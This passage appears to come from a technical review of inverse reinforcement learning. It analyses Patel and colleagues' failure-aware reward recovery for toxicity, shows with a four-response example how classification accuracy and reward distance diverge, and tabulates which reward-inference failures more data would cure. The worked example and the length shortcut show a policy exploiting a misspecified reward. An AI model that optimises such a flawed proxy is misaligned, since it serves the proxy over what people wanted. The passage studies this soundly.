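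Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, try to reduce the ambiguity by focusing on difficult cases. They generate one response from a language model before toxicity training and one after it, and treat the second as preferred. Their method finds pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally, then requires a clearer preference on those pairs. It can identify them from small score margins alone or with the help of toxicity labels.

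They also measure the distance between the recovered and true rewards directly. They subtract each reward's average, rescale the scores so that their absolute values sum to one, and add up the absolute differences. The result is 0 for rewards that differ only by a constant and a positive scale, and 2 for opposite ones. The following results are for the 410-million-parameter model:

| Method | F1 | Distance from true reward |
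|---|---|---|
| Standard maximum-margin | 0.747 | 0.686 |
| Standard maximum-entropy | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Failure-aware maximum-entropy, using labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |
| Failure-aware maximum-entropy, using small margins | 0.802 | 0.822 |

The version that classified best was further from the true reward than either standard method. The figures Patel and colleagues report contradict their claim that the version using small margins was closest to the true reward. The reported distances also had a larger spread for their methods than for the standard ones.

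Patel and colleagues prove that requiring larger margins on difficult pairs shrinks the set of rewards that fit. But in the maximum-margin version, this mostly removes rewards whose scale is too small. If a reward already scores every preferred response at least 1 higher than the alternative, doubling that reward satisfies a requirement of 2. The distance measure ignores scale, so the proof doesn't show that the remaining rewards are closer to the true one. The rewards were still useful in practice. When they were used to train another small language model, about 6% of its outputs were toxic, compared with 9% when training with the reward from standard IRL and 4% with the true reward.

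Four responses are enough to show how accuracy and distance can disagree. The first two are toxic:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 | Accuracy | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | −9 | −1 | 1 | 9 | 100% | 0 |
| Candidate X | −1 | −9 | 9 | 1 | 100% | 1.6 |
| Candidate Y | −9 | 1 | −1 | 9 | 50% | 0.2 |

With a threshold at zero, X classifies every response correctly, and Y makes two mistakes between responses of similar value. But a policy that maximises X will choose response 3, whose true reward is 1, while one that maximises Y will choose response 4, whose true reward is 9.

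Predicting held-out preferences has a further weakness when the pairs come from the same two language models. Suppose training also made the responses shorter, so the trained model's response is the shorter one in 95% of pairs. A reward that only favours short responses will predict 95% of held-out pairs correctly, even if the training objective did not include length.

An auditor who can see both models' probabilities has more information than the sampled responses provide. If training with a KL penalty had reached its optimum, the auditor could use the formula behind DPO to calculate the exact difference in reward between any two responses to the same prompt. Real training usually stops short of the optimum, and even exact differences would describe the reward model used in training, which may misrepresent what people wanted.

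### Which failures would more data cure?

More data from the same source can fix a wrongly inferred reward function only if that source sometimes produces cases that contradict the function.

| Failure | Would more of the same data cure it? | What else could help |
|---|---|---|
| A rare response wins its only comparison by luck | Yes, if each pair keeps the same frequency | Pessimism until more comparisons arrive |
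| The goal has its typical position in 90% of training environments | In principle, because the other 10% contradict the false reward | Asking about the exceptions first |
| No recording shows the spoon behind the person's head | No | Recordings that include that position |
| The reward model cannot see the food | No | Adding the food to its inputs |
| People give too little weight to early events | No | A better model of how people choose |
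| Toxicity training always shortens responses too | No | Pairs in which length and toxicity point in opposite directions |

A large number of comparisons can make the data seem more varied than they are. The robot experiments used 52,326 comparisons, which is exactly the number of pairs that 324 recordings can form. Comparing every pair shows how the recordings rank, but not how people would judge behaviour that appears in none of them.

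The scratching task shows that having the right information may still not be enough. Tien and colleagues tried more comparisons, a larger network, perfect labels and inputs with no distracting features. The network's inputs included everything that determined the true reward, but the robot still failed to scratch the itch. A successful scratch required touching the right place, moving far enough from the previous point of contact and not pressing too hard. Performance improved greatly only when they added an input that directly indicated a successful scratch.
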